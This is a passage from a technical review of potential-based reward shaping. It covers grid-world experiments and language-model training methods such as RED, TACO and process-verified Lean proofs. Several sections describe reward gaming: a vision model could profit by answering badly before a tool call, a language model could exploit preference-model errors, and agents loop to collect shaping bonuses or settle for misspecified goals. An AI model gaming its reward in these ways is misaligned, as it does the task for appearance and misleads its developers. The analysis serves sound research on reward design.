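Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim numerically on a task with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. Moving forward leads from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to s₀ from either s₀ or s₁. With γ = 0.9, moving forward twice from s₀ yields a discounted return of 0.9. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward.

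One of these potentials is 1 in every state, and the paper reports a shaped value of 0.71 for the best policy. This equals 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 − 1, so the final state must have kept its potential of 1. If that potential had been set to zero, the shaped value would have been −0.1.

The four potentials happened not to change the best policy, but others do. If Φ is −3 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, the values from s₀ are:

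| Behaviour | Value with shaping |
|---|---|
| Finish directly | 0.9 + 0.81 × (−3) = −1.53 |
| Stay in s₀ forever | −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.00 |
| Alternate between s₀ and s₁ forever | −0.09 / (1 − 0.81) = −0.47 |

The best policy is now never to finish the episode, and because this potential is bounded, it contradicts the general claim. The language model's scores cannot be negative, but positive scores can also mislead an agent when an episode can end in more than one way, as in the room with two exits. Setting the final potential to zero prevents both problems. The numerical test could not have revealed the error with subgoals either, because its potentials do not use subgoals.

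Hounwanou and colleagues switched off the shaping in their training experiment because running the language model about twice per step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks, so the results do not test it. Agents that received only the current subgoal as an extra input succeeded in 9.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 28.1 per cent for agents without a language model. With three runs each and only 30,000 training steps, the difference could be due to chance. The program also never advanced to a second subgoal, because it looked for phrases such as "unlock the door" and the language model had worded its subgoals differently.

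## Potentials in the training of language models

A language model can also be the learner. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The episode ends when the model writes a stop token or reaches the length limit. The task reward usually comes only at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers often do not discount later rewards, so γ is 1.

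In language model training, a potential can be a score for a partial answer, with each step rewarded by the change in that score. *RED* (2024) takes these scores from the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives the bare prompt 0.2, the first sentence 0.5, the first two sentences 0.3 and the finished answer 0.8. The three sentences then receive 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 instead of a single reward of 0.8 at the end. Potential-based shaping with zero potential in the terminal state gives the same numbers, since the last sentence receives the task reward of 0.8 minus the potential of 0.3. The total reward for every answer to this prompt is 0.2 below its original reward, so the ranking of answers stays the same.

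Other scores for partial answers resemble the plan-based potentials. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) counts how many intermediate results of a reference solution the model has reached. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards the gain in estimated potential from one segment of reasoning to the next, with a discount factor that depends on the segment's length. This discount also changes the task by penalizing long segments, unless the learner discounts by the same factor.

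The terminal condition is a problem here too. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a potential that measures reasoning quality, but its shaping rewards add up to the quality score of the finished response. A terminal potential of zero would remove this score. Because the score differs between answers, leaving it in can change which policy is optimal.

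### Spreading a final score over the tokens

Chan and colleagues divide the final score according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token contributed to the model's internal summary of the answer. They take the weights from the last layer and rescale them to sum to 1 over the answer. If r is the final score and αₜ the weight of token t, the token earns

αₜ × r

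in addition to the task reward. A token with a weight of 0.1 in an answer that scores 8 earns 0.8.

Chan and colleagues prove policy invariance with the potential Φ(s) = r × (α₁ + … + αₜ), where t is the last token written. This potential ends at r instead of zero, so the whole answer earns 2r. Doubling every score preserves the ranking of answers, but it halves the relative weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In their experiments, they avoid this by mixing the original reward with the shaping reward so that the total stays at r.

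A more serious problem is that r and the weights depend on tokens that the model has not yet written, so the potential is not a function of the partial answer. The rewards for a complete answer still add up to the right total, but PPO, the algorithm used in the experiments, evaluates each token by the rewards that follow it. Suppose the model is halfway through an answer and can continue in two ways, and the attention shares are its only reward.

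| Continuation | Final score | Attention on the first half | Reward still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A gives the better answer, but B has more reward to come, so the learner can end up preferring B. The partial scores in *RED* avoid this problem because they depend only on the text so far.

The method did well on all three test tasks. The table gives the average reward during training. The last column is for training in which every token received an equal share of the final score.

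| Task | Reward at the end | Attention shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 8.32 | 6.60 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.18 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.55 | 6.44 |

When the reward was divided among tokens according to attention weights, the film-review model needed fewer than half the steps to match the best result of ordinary training. In dialogue, dividing the reward equally produced most of the gain, so the benefit there came mainly from having a reward at every token. Attention weights are always positive, so good and bad passages in the same answer receive rewards of the same sign.

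The domain knowledge in this method is a model of human preferences, which also supplies the task reward. Shaping cannot correct the preference model's errors, and faster training may lead the language model to exploit them sooner. If it did, the reward would keep rising while independent judges stopped preferring the answers. Chan and colleagues had an automatic judge compare answers, and it preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares in 69.3 per cent of comparisons.

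### Locating the first error in a proof

A checker can supply more reliable knowledge. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train models to write proofs for Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. Each tactic receives a score φ:

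- 1 if the whole proof is correct,
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error,
- −0.10 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

The training algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several proofs of the same theorem, four in this case, and the program compares them with each other instead of with a learned value function. With a result g of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a failed one, every token receives the advantage

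(g − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes a token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic, also receives φ minus the group mean of g.

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 theorems. The table gives the percentage of test theorems that the STP-Lean model proved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
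|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole-proof and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The gains over whole-proof reward are at most 1.4 points, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.0. Removing the rule that everything after the first error counts as wrong lowered the result on MiniF2F with 64 attempts from 59.2 to 58.2.

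Kim and Yun explain their scores using an ideal potential, the probability that the model will complete the partial proof correctly. If a valid tactic raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and an error in the next tactic reduces it to zero, the ideal shaping rewards are 0.1 and −0.3. Because nobody knows the true probability, the program uses fixed scores of −0.05 for the valid tactic and −0.10 for the error. These scores penalise even the valid tactic and preserve only the order of the ideal rewards.

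Kim and Yun also show that the scores along any single proof equal the differences of some potential, found by working backwards from zero at the end. But the theorem requires each state to have the same potential across all proofs, and this method can give one state different potentials. A correct proof with three tactics gives the empty proof a potential of −3, while a correct proof with five gives it −5. Kim and Yun therefore do not claim a guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

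Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which could not handle the unknown function in the problem. Only this last call received the larger penalty, although the substitutions had led nowhere. If such errors were common, the error-free part of failed proofs would grow during training without more proofs succeeding. Time limits introduce another error, because the program treats a proof as failed if it takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check, which favours short proofs.

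### Probing the answer before and after a tool call

Questions about images have no equivalent of Lean to check each step, but a program can ask the model for an early answer. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a model that can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate an image. Just before the model uses this tool, the program makes it give a short answer, a₁. It does the same after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it, which gives a₂. A checker compares both with the known solution and assigns a score r of 1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. The reward for the tool call is

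Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁).

A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one receives a reward of 2, and a call that changes nothing receives 0. If a call makes a right answer wrong, the program switches this reward off and penalises the call through the reward for the final answer. The program also withholds credit or blame for the final answer from parts of the response that did not cause it.

The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 68.1 per cent over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for the next-best model of its kind. These models differ in their training data as well as their rewards, so tests that change only one component are more informative. On five of the benchmarks, the full method scored 72.0. Rewarding the sum of the two probe scores instead of their difference lowered this to 67.5, because the model could raise both scores by writing its answer early, which increases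 their sum but not their difference.

However, a model can still gain by delaying its answer. The probe score acts as a potential with γ = 1, but the program rewards only the change across the tool call. Full potential-based shaping would also reward the change from the question to the first probe and subtract the last potential at the end. The table compares the two schemes for two answers that both end up correct, with a potential of 0 for the bare question.

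| Behaviour | Potential before the call | Potential after the call | Reward in TACO | Full potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer before the call | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Finds the answer through the call | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 |

A model could therefore earn more by reasoning badly before the call. If the first probe became less accurate during training while final accuracy held steady, that would reveal this behavior. Feng and colleagues found that their model gave shorter responses and answered faster than comparable models, which suggests that unnecessary calls did not become dominant.

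They call the connection to potentials a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the complete method. The probe only approximates a state's value, and the program normalises the rewards within each group of answers.

### What dividing by the group's spread does

In GRPO, all answers in a group start from the same prompt. Exact potential-based shaping therefore changes each answer's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. If training compares only total rewards, the shaping has no effect. To influence training, a method has to use the rewards of individual steps or leave a difference in the totals, which GRPO can then enlarge when it divides by the standard deviation.

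Suppose four answers end with potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the program does not set the final potential to zero. The shaping reward has a weight of 0.1, and a correct answer earns a task reward of 1.

| Answer | Shaping reward | Advantage if only A is correct | Advantage if all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.73 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.04 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.06 | −0.58 | 0.45 |
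| D | 0.08 | −0.53 | 1.34 |

When A is correct, the standard deviation is 0.42 and the task reward almost entirely determines the advantages. When all four are wrong, the standard deviation is only 0.022, and the gap between the advantages of B and D grows from about 0.1 to 1.8. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would not help, because the differences and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages in the last column would be only −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03.

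*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes language-model agents that carried out household tasks in a text environment and predicted what they would observe after each action. The shaping reward was the change in prediction accuracy multiplied by a small weight. At the end of training, agents without this reward succeeded in 49.5 per cent of tasks, while agents with it succeeded in between 0 and 1 per cent at weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The agents with the shaping reward had learned to stay in familiar situations, where they predicted perfectly but failed the task.

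When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents succeeded in 51.6 per cent of tasks with the prediction reward and 52.6 per cent without it, so the reward no longer did harm but brought no benefit. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but agents then succeeded in only 39.6 per cent of tasks. These figures come from single training runs. Even without normalisation, the 1999 theorem would not have applied, because the potential measured the agent's own predictions.

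Another option is to normalise each reward separately, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes for training with several objectives. If one of two answers earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one objective or both. Separate normalisation preserves the difference, and it worked better in Liu and colleagues' experiments than removing the division by the standard deviation. But their rewards were all for things they wanted from the model, such as correctness and proper format, whereas shaping reward is only guidance. In Wang's experiment, separate normalisation left success at 31.2 per cent.

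*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by the extra signal instead of adding the two, so the extra signal has no effect when every answer earns zero. This prevents the problem but also removes guidance when the task reward provides none.

Kim and Yun divide only the whole-proof reward, so the tactic advantages remain at −0.05 and −0.10 if all four proofs fail. Feng and colleagues normalise both rewards separately and then multiply the probe advantage by 0.15, so the division cannot cancel this weight. The probe reward can still determine the whole update, for example when all the final answers are correct and equally well formatted. If two of four such answers were already correct before the tool call and two were not, their values of Δ are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The weighted advantages are then −0.15 for the first two and 0.15 for the others, so training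 favours the answers that were wrong before the tool call.

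## What potentials do to learning in practice

Dividing by a group's spread is only one feature of learning algorithms that the 1999 theorem does not cover. The theorem compares policies by their discounted reward over whole episodes, but an agent in training has only single-step rewards, a half-trained network's estimates and a limited number of steps. According to Hounwanou and colleagues, policy invariance concerns what learning converges to, not how fast, and a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) lists function approximation and exploration heuristics among the factors that keep agents from reaching the true optimum in reasonable time. Results so far have been mixed. Agents trained on reversed labels still learned to open a door, while potentials derived from the agent's own value estimates hurt performance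 in 6 of 40 Atari games.

### Progress and the per-step term

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. The second, the per-step term, depends only on the state the agent ends up in. It adds a small reward at each step if that state's potential is negative and a small penalty if it is positive.

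Suppose the goal is 12 cells away, Φ is minus the remaining distance divided by 12, and γ is 0.99. The first step towards the goal gives a shaping reward of 0.083 for progress plus a per-step term of 0.009. Turning on the spot at the start gives 0.01 despite making no progress. If the agent keeps turning for 324 steps, the time limit in the experiments, its shaping rewards add up to 3.24. The table compares this with reaching the goal in 20 steps, for which the task reward is 0.94.

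| Episode | Total reward without discounting | Total reward with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot until the time limit | 3.24 | 0.96 |
| Reaching the goal in 20 steps | about 2.0 | 1.78 |

The discounted totals rank the two episodes correctly, as the theorem requires. But a developer who monitors training by adding up the rewards without discounting would conclude that turning on the spot is better.

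The agent may not learn from the discounted totals either. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that evaluates an action from the critic's errors over the following steps, giving later errors less weight. With their settings, an error 50 steps later has a weight of about 0.05. For the rest of the episode, PPO relies on the critic's estimates, so the shaping rewards cancel properly only once the critic has learned them. The software also rescales all rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Bahrpeyma warns that such rescaling can change the size of the shaping reward relative to the task reward, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

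### Adding a constant to the potential

The per-step term also explains why adding a constant c to the potential affects learning. The reward for every ordinary step falls by (1 − γ)c. The reward for the step into a terminal state falls by c, because the terminal potential has to stay at zero. The discounted return of every episode that ends in a terminal state therefore falls by c, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

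According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), the first update to an action's value raises it when the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value Q₀. They choose the constant so that steps to a higher potential meet this condition and steps to a lower one do not.

Even the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, does not guarantee fast learning. In a grid of 25 by 25 cells, Q-learning with this potential converged quickly from initial values of 0, but not within 100,000 steps from 1 or −1. The best actions earn a shaped reward of 0 and all others earn less. From an initial value of 1, the estimate for each action falls when the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all. From −1, the estimate for almost any action rises, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

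If r is the task reward for an ordinary step, their formula is equivalent to adding

c = r / (1 − γ) − Q₀.

Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for tabular learners, shaping with a potential is equivalent to adding that potential to the initial Q-values. The shifted potential therefore acts like initial values of Q₀ + Φ(s) + c, which equals Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ). Since r/(1 − γ) is the value of never finishing, each state starts at that value plus its original potential, whatever Q₀ was.

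Müller and Kudenko tested the formula in the same kind of grid, with potentials based on the distance to the goal and γ = 0.95. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, agents with initial values of −1, 0 and 1 each needed a different constant. Only the constant from the formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

When every step instead gave a reward of −1, again only the constant from the formula helped, but in some runs the agent never learned. With initial values of 0, the constant is −20, which makes the potentials strongly negative. The program set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal, so the agent received a bonus of up to 20 wherever it was when time ran out. Some agents kept returning to a place where they had received this bonus. Bootstrapping at the time limit and keeping the ordinary potential there would remove the bonus.

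The last two tests used DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network. In cart-pole, where each step earns a reward of 1, the potential increased as the pole became more upright. Shaping sped up learning when the constant added to the potential was zero or positive, but agents hardly learned at all when it was negative. The terminal rule probably explains this. With a constant of −100, dropping the pole earns a shaping reward of about 100.

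In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. The best constant was −100, as the formula predicts for initial values near zero. Only −100 and zero led to policies that solved the task reliably. Each setting had ten training runs.

### Keeping the potential below the goal reward

The size of the potential matters most on the last step. The goal has zero potential, so entering it from state s earns r_g − Φ(s), where r_g is the goal reward. If Q-values start at zero, the agent's first success raises the Q-value of that step only if Φ(s), the potential next to the goal, is smaller than r_g.

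For example, suppose the potential in the corridor rises evenly from 0 in cell 0 towards 1.5, reaching 1.40 in cell 28 and 1.45 in cell 29. Entering the goal from cell 29 then gives a reward of 1 − 1.45 = −0.45, while stepping back gives 0.95 × 1.40 − 1.45 = −0.12. Entering the goal is still better by about 0.10 once the agent's value estimates are accurate, but its first experiences make turning back look better. The vision-model system avoids this by capping its potentials at 0.9.

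For other initial values, the condition is Φ(s) < r_g − Q₀. (Müller and Kudenko's version has (1 − γ)Q₀ instead of Q₀, which would be right only if further value followed the terminal state.)

The potential also has a lower limit. If ordinary steps and failures both earn 0 and Q-values start at zero, ending an episode in failure earns −Φ(s), which is a penalty only if Φ(s) is positive. In such a task, the potential should lie between zero and the goal reward. A potential equal to negative distance violates the lower limit everywhere.

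No potential can satisfy both limits if every step has the same task reward, including the step into the goal. The task reward has to differ between success and failure, because the terminal potential is zero in both cases.

### Small changes in a continuous potential

In continuous tasks, a single step often changes the potential only slightly, and the per-step term can then outweigh the progress. If the potential rises from Φ(s) by δ, the shaping reward is

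γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s).

When the potential is positive, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is negative whenever the increase in potential, δ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. For γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, this threshold is about 0.008, so a robot arm that raises its potential by 0.005 receives a small penalty. When the potential is negative, small steps that lower it earn a small reward.

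Müller and Kudenko conclude that no continuous potential can always give both improvements and setbacks the right sign. By the formula, a positive potential causes the most trouble near the goal and a negative one far from it, although they state the reverse.

Exponential potentials, introduced earlier for long plans, make the threshold the same in every state. If 32^Φ(s) replaces Φ(s) and γ is 0.99, any rise in Φ of more than about 0.003 earns a positive shaping reward. Smaller improvements still get the wrong sign. The uniform threshold requires the added constant to match the task reward and the initial values.

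### A controlled comparison of two distances

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how these effects combine in one learner. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on shortest-path distance, both of which met the theorem's conditions. They chose their main comparisons and statistical tests before starting the runs.

The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In both, the agent has to cross a 9 by 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The barrier and its opening change position from episode to episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

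The study consisted of 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with ten runs per condition. The measure is the area under the success curve, roughly the average success rate throughout training. All evaluations used only the task reward.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
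| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the larger view (p = 0.014) and by 0.34 with the smaller one (p = 0.010). It also beat training without shaping, by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one, though the 0.27 difference is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference compared with training without shaping.

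The main difficulty in LavaCrossing was finding the opening. By the end of training, agents without shaping died in about 2 per cent of episodes but ran out of time in 22 per cent, mostly without crossing the barrier. Among agents with the larger view, those given the straight-line potential failed this way in 23 per cent of episodes, compared with 6 per cent for those given the shortest-path potential, which leads through the opening.

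In SimpleCrossing with the larger view, agents learned so well without shaping that they had little room to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning by 0.12 (p = 0.002), the study's clearest evidence that a valid potential can do harm. The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but its runs varied so much that the difference from no shaping was not significant.

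Another 20 runs gave agents a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increasing it. None of these agents learned either task. They moved in loops and collected about 11 points of bonus in an episode that ran out of time, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 points of shaping reward for agents with the straight-line potential. Both groups received the same distance information, so the difference came from the form of the reward.

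Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They measured how many steps agents took from the barrier to the goal and found no such effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

### Why more agents died in the lava

Both potentials increased deaths early in training. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

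| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.289 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.582 | 0.430 |

The cause is the zero potential at terminal states, which rewards a step into lava when all other potentials are negative. From a cell with potential −0.5, that step gives a reward of 0.5 immediately. Staying put gives 0.005 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.5 only if the agent stays forever. An untrained critic's estimates do not yet include those future rewards, so stepping into lava looks better.

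The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it rewards the agent for moving towards the lava whenever the barrier lies between the agent and the goal. The shortest-path potential rewards the agent for moving towards the opening.

In another ten runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. This did not improve learning, and the death rate was 0.563. The change discourages agents from entering those cells, but it also raises the reward for stepping into the lava from there by 0.118, because the agent is leaving a lower potential. It penalises the opening too, which is next to lava.

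Adding 1 to the potential would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a penalty. The study tried this constant only in SimpleCrossing, for a different reason.

### Runs that never learned

In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. They moved in loops until time ran out in almost every episode. The other seven learned it well, as did all ten with the larger view.

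The per-step term seemed a likely cause of the loops. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time earned a total undiscounted reward of 2.5 to 2.8, while one that reached the goal earned only 2.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turns the per-step reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, whereas none of the agents without shaping failed, so the per-step term alone does not explain the loops.

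The added constant also has a drawback. With a starting distance of 12 cells, the step into the goal now has a shaping reward of −0.92, which nearly cancels the task reward of about 0.94. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents were still succeeding in less than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three before the constant was added.

The cause of the failures is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two possible causes but did not test either. The critic may be unable to learn values that depend on the agent's position when it sees only 25 cells, or the rescaling of rewards may be responsible.

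The study tests one algorithm, with one group of settings, on two small grids. Ten runs per condition are enough to detect large differences in average success, but not to estimate how often rare failures occur. The death rates and the experiment with the added constant were exploratory, so both need confirmation in new runs.

Potentials also hurt learning in a grid world from *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety during training. Potentials generated from reward machines slightly destabilised one algorithm and left it with a suboptimal policy. With a second algorithm, the agent learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

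### A perfect potential in a noisy task

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested whether these problems disappear when the potential is exactly right. They chose a trading game with a known mathematical solution, so they could use the exact optimal value function as the potential. They trained PPO agents to play a broker who has to choose how fast to trade while clients' orders arrive partly at random.

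Over five runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the gain was not reliable. The network was large enough to reproduce the optimal action when trained on it directly, but the critics could not reliably rank similar actions.

Shaping also increased the spread of the single-step rewards by about 75 per cent. In the corridor, every correct step receives zero reward under the ideal potential, but in a task with chance events the reward for a correct step is zero only on average. For example, without discounting, the best action might lead from a state with value 1 to a state with value 0 or 2, with equal probability. The agent then receives −1 or +1 for the same correct choice, and has to average over many attempts to learn that it was right.

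### When shaping shortens learning

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward horizon to explain the benefit of shaping. The reward horizon is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to tell from the rewards which first action is best. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every plan of this length in each state it needs to learn about.

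In the corridor without shaping, the horizon at the start is 30 steps, and there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, sequences of 30 moves. With the potential −d/30, the first reward distinguishes right from left, so the horizon is one step and there are two options to compare. Learning time grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on the number of states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states.

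The definition's second condition is that noise must not hide the difference between actions. The number of attempts needed to compare two plans is proportional to the sum of the variances of their returns, divided by the squared difference between their average returns. If that difference stays the same, a 75 per cent wider spread in returns requires about three times as many attempts. A potential can therefore shorten the horizon and still fail to speed up learning, which may be what happened in the trading game.

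Laud and DeJong tested the effect of delay on a simulated walking robot that learned by Q-learning. They kept the same shaping function but gave the robot the shaping reward at different intervals, each time as an average over the preceding actions. The table shows how many episodes the robot needed before it walked 11 metres on average.

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
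| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

They do not say that this shaping was potential-based, so the result is evidence about the timing of feedback in general.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a different measure of difficulty, the effective horizon. Its simplest version assumes an agent that tries each action, moves at random for the rest of the episode and compares the average returns. The effective horizon is short if a few such trials are enough to identify the best action. They used it to predict how shaping would change learning time in 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

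The effective horizon is less useful for studying potentials than the reward horizon. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping changes the return of every trial from a given state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the comparison between actions doesn't change, and neither does the effective horizon. Any predicted change must come from a nonzero potential when a time limit ends the episode, or from the approximations used to calculate the effective horizon.

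Prior knowledge can also save time by showing which parts of a task the agent can ignore. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) assume that the developer has a rough value estimate Ṽ(s) and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than βṼ(s). Their algorithm uses the estimate to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its learned values. It uses the same kind of knowledge as potential-based shaping, but is a different method.

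Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.6, while another action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.3. If β is 1.5, the second action is worth at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the algorithm soon stops choosing it and no longer visits states it can reach only through that action. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term in their bound on lost reward depends on the number of states that remain, not the total.

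In one set of simulations, the benefit of a potential function was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. The benefit was much smaller when the agent started at one end with the goal at the other, since there was no wrong direction to rule out. Moderate errors in the estimates did little harm in an open grid, but in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor estimates along those paths slowed learning considerably.

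## Checking an automatically built potential against the intended behaviour

Policy invariance means that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the task reward. If that reward expresses the intended behaviour badly, any unintended behaviour it makes optimal remains optimal after shaping, and a good potential helps the agent learn it sooner.

### A perfect potential for the wrong task

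Suppose the agent in the corridor of 31 cells is a robot that has to deliver a parcel to cell 30, and that it can now also stand still. The developer sets a task reward of 1 for the delivery and, because the robot should pass a checkpoint in cell 15, adds 0.1 for every step that ends there. With γ = 0.95, standing at the checkpoint forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, while going on to deliver the parcel is worth 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. The optimal policy is to walk to the checkpoint and stay there. Even in cell 29, one step from the delivery point, turning back to the checkpoint is worth about 1.03, while delivering the parcel is worth 1.

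The ideal potential for this task is its optimal value function, with zero in cell 30. It gives the following rewards.

| Step | Task reward | Task reward plus shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the wall in cell 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Standing still at the checkpoint | 0.1 | 0 |
| From the checkpoint to cell 16 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Delivering the parcel from cell 29 | 1 | −0.03 |

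Without shaping, a robot that acts at random takes 360 steps on average to find the checkpoint. With this potential, the robot can identify the best action in every cell from the next reward alone, so it soon learns to stop at the checkpoint without delivering the parcel. Its task return from cell 0 rises to 0.98, compared with 0.27 for a robot that delivers the parcel directly, so the learning curve looks like a success.

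### How often experts misstate the task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often experienced people make such mistakes. They gave 30 participants, mostly doctoral students who knew reinforcement learning, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food and water are in two randomly chosen corners, and the agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1.

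Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward function gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. To separate problems with the reward from problems with the learning algorithm or its settings, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compute the best policy for each participant's reward, then compared its score with that of the best policy for the correct reward.

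With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of the experts failed to encode the task for all layouts. One participant set the reward to −1 for an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

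Most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each state was, as the developer of the checkpoint reward had done. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

The study covered one small task and offered a bonus for the best trained agents, so participants had reason to use the reward as a training aid. Nearly all of them added guidance to it, although the available algorithms could learn from the correct reward. That guidance would have been safer in a potential. With Φ = 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty, Φ = 0 otherwise and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.005 of reward for each unnecessary step at the water instead of gaining 0.3. But the developer must be able to state the true measure of success, as Booth and colleagues could in their grid world.

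In larger projects, outsiders often cannot check even the basic conditions of the theorem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers in detail, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Agents with a limited view

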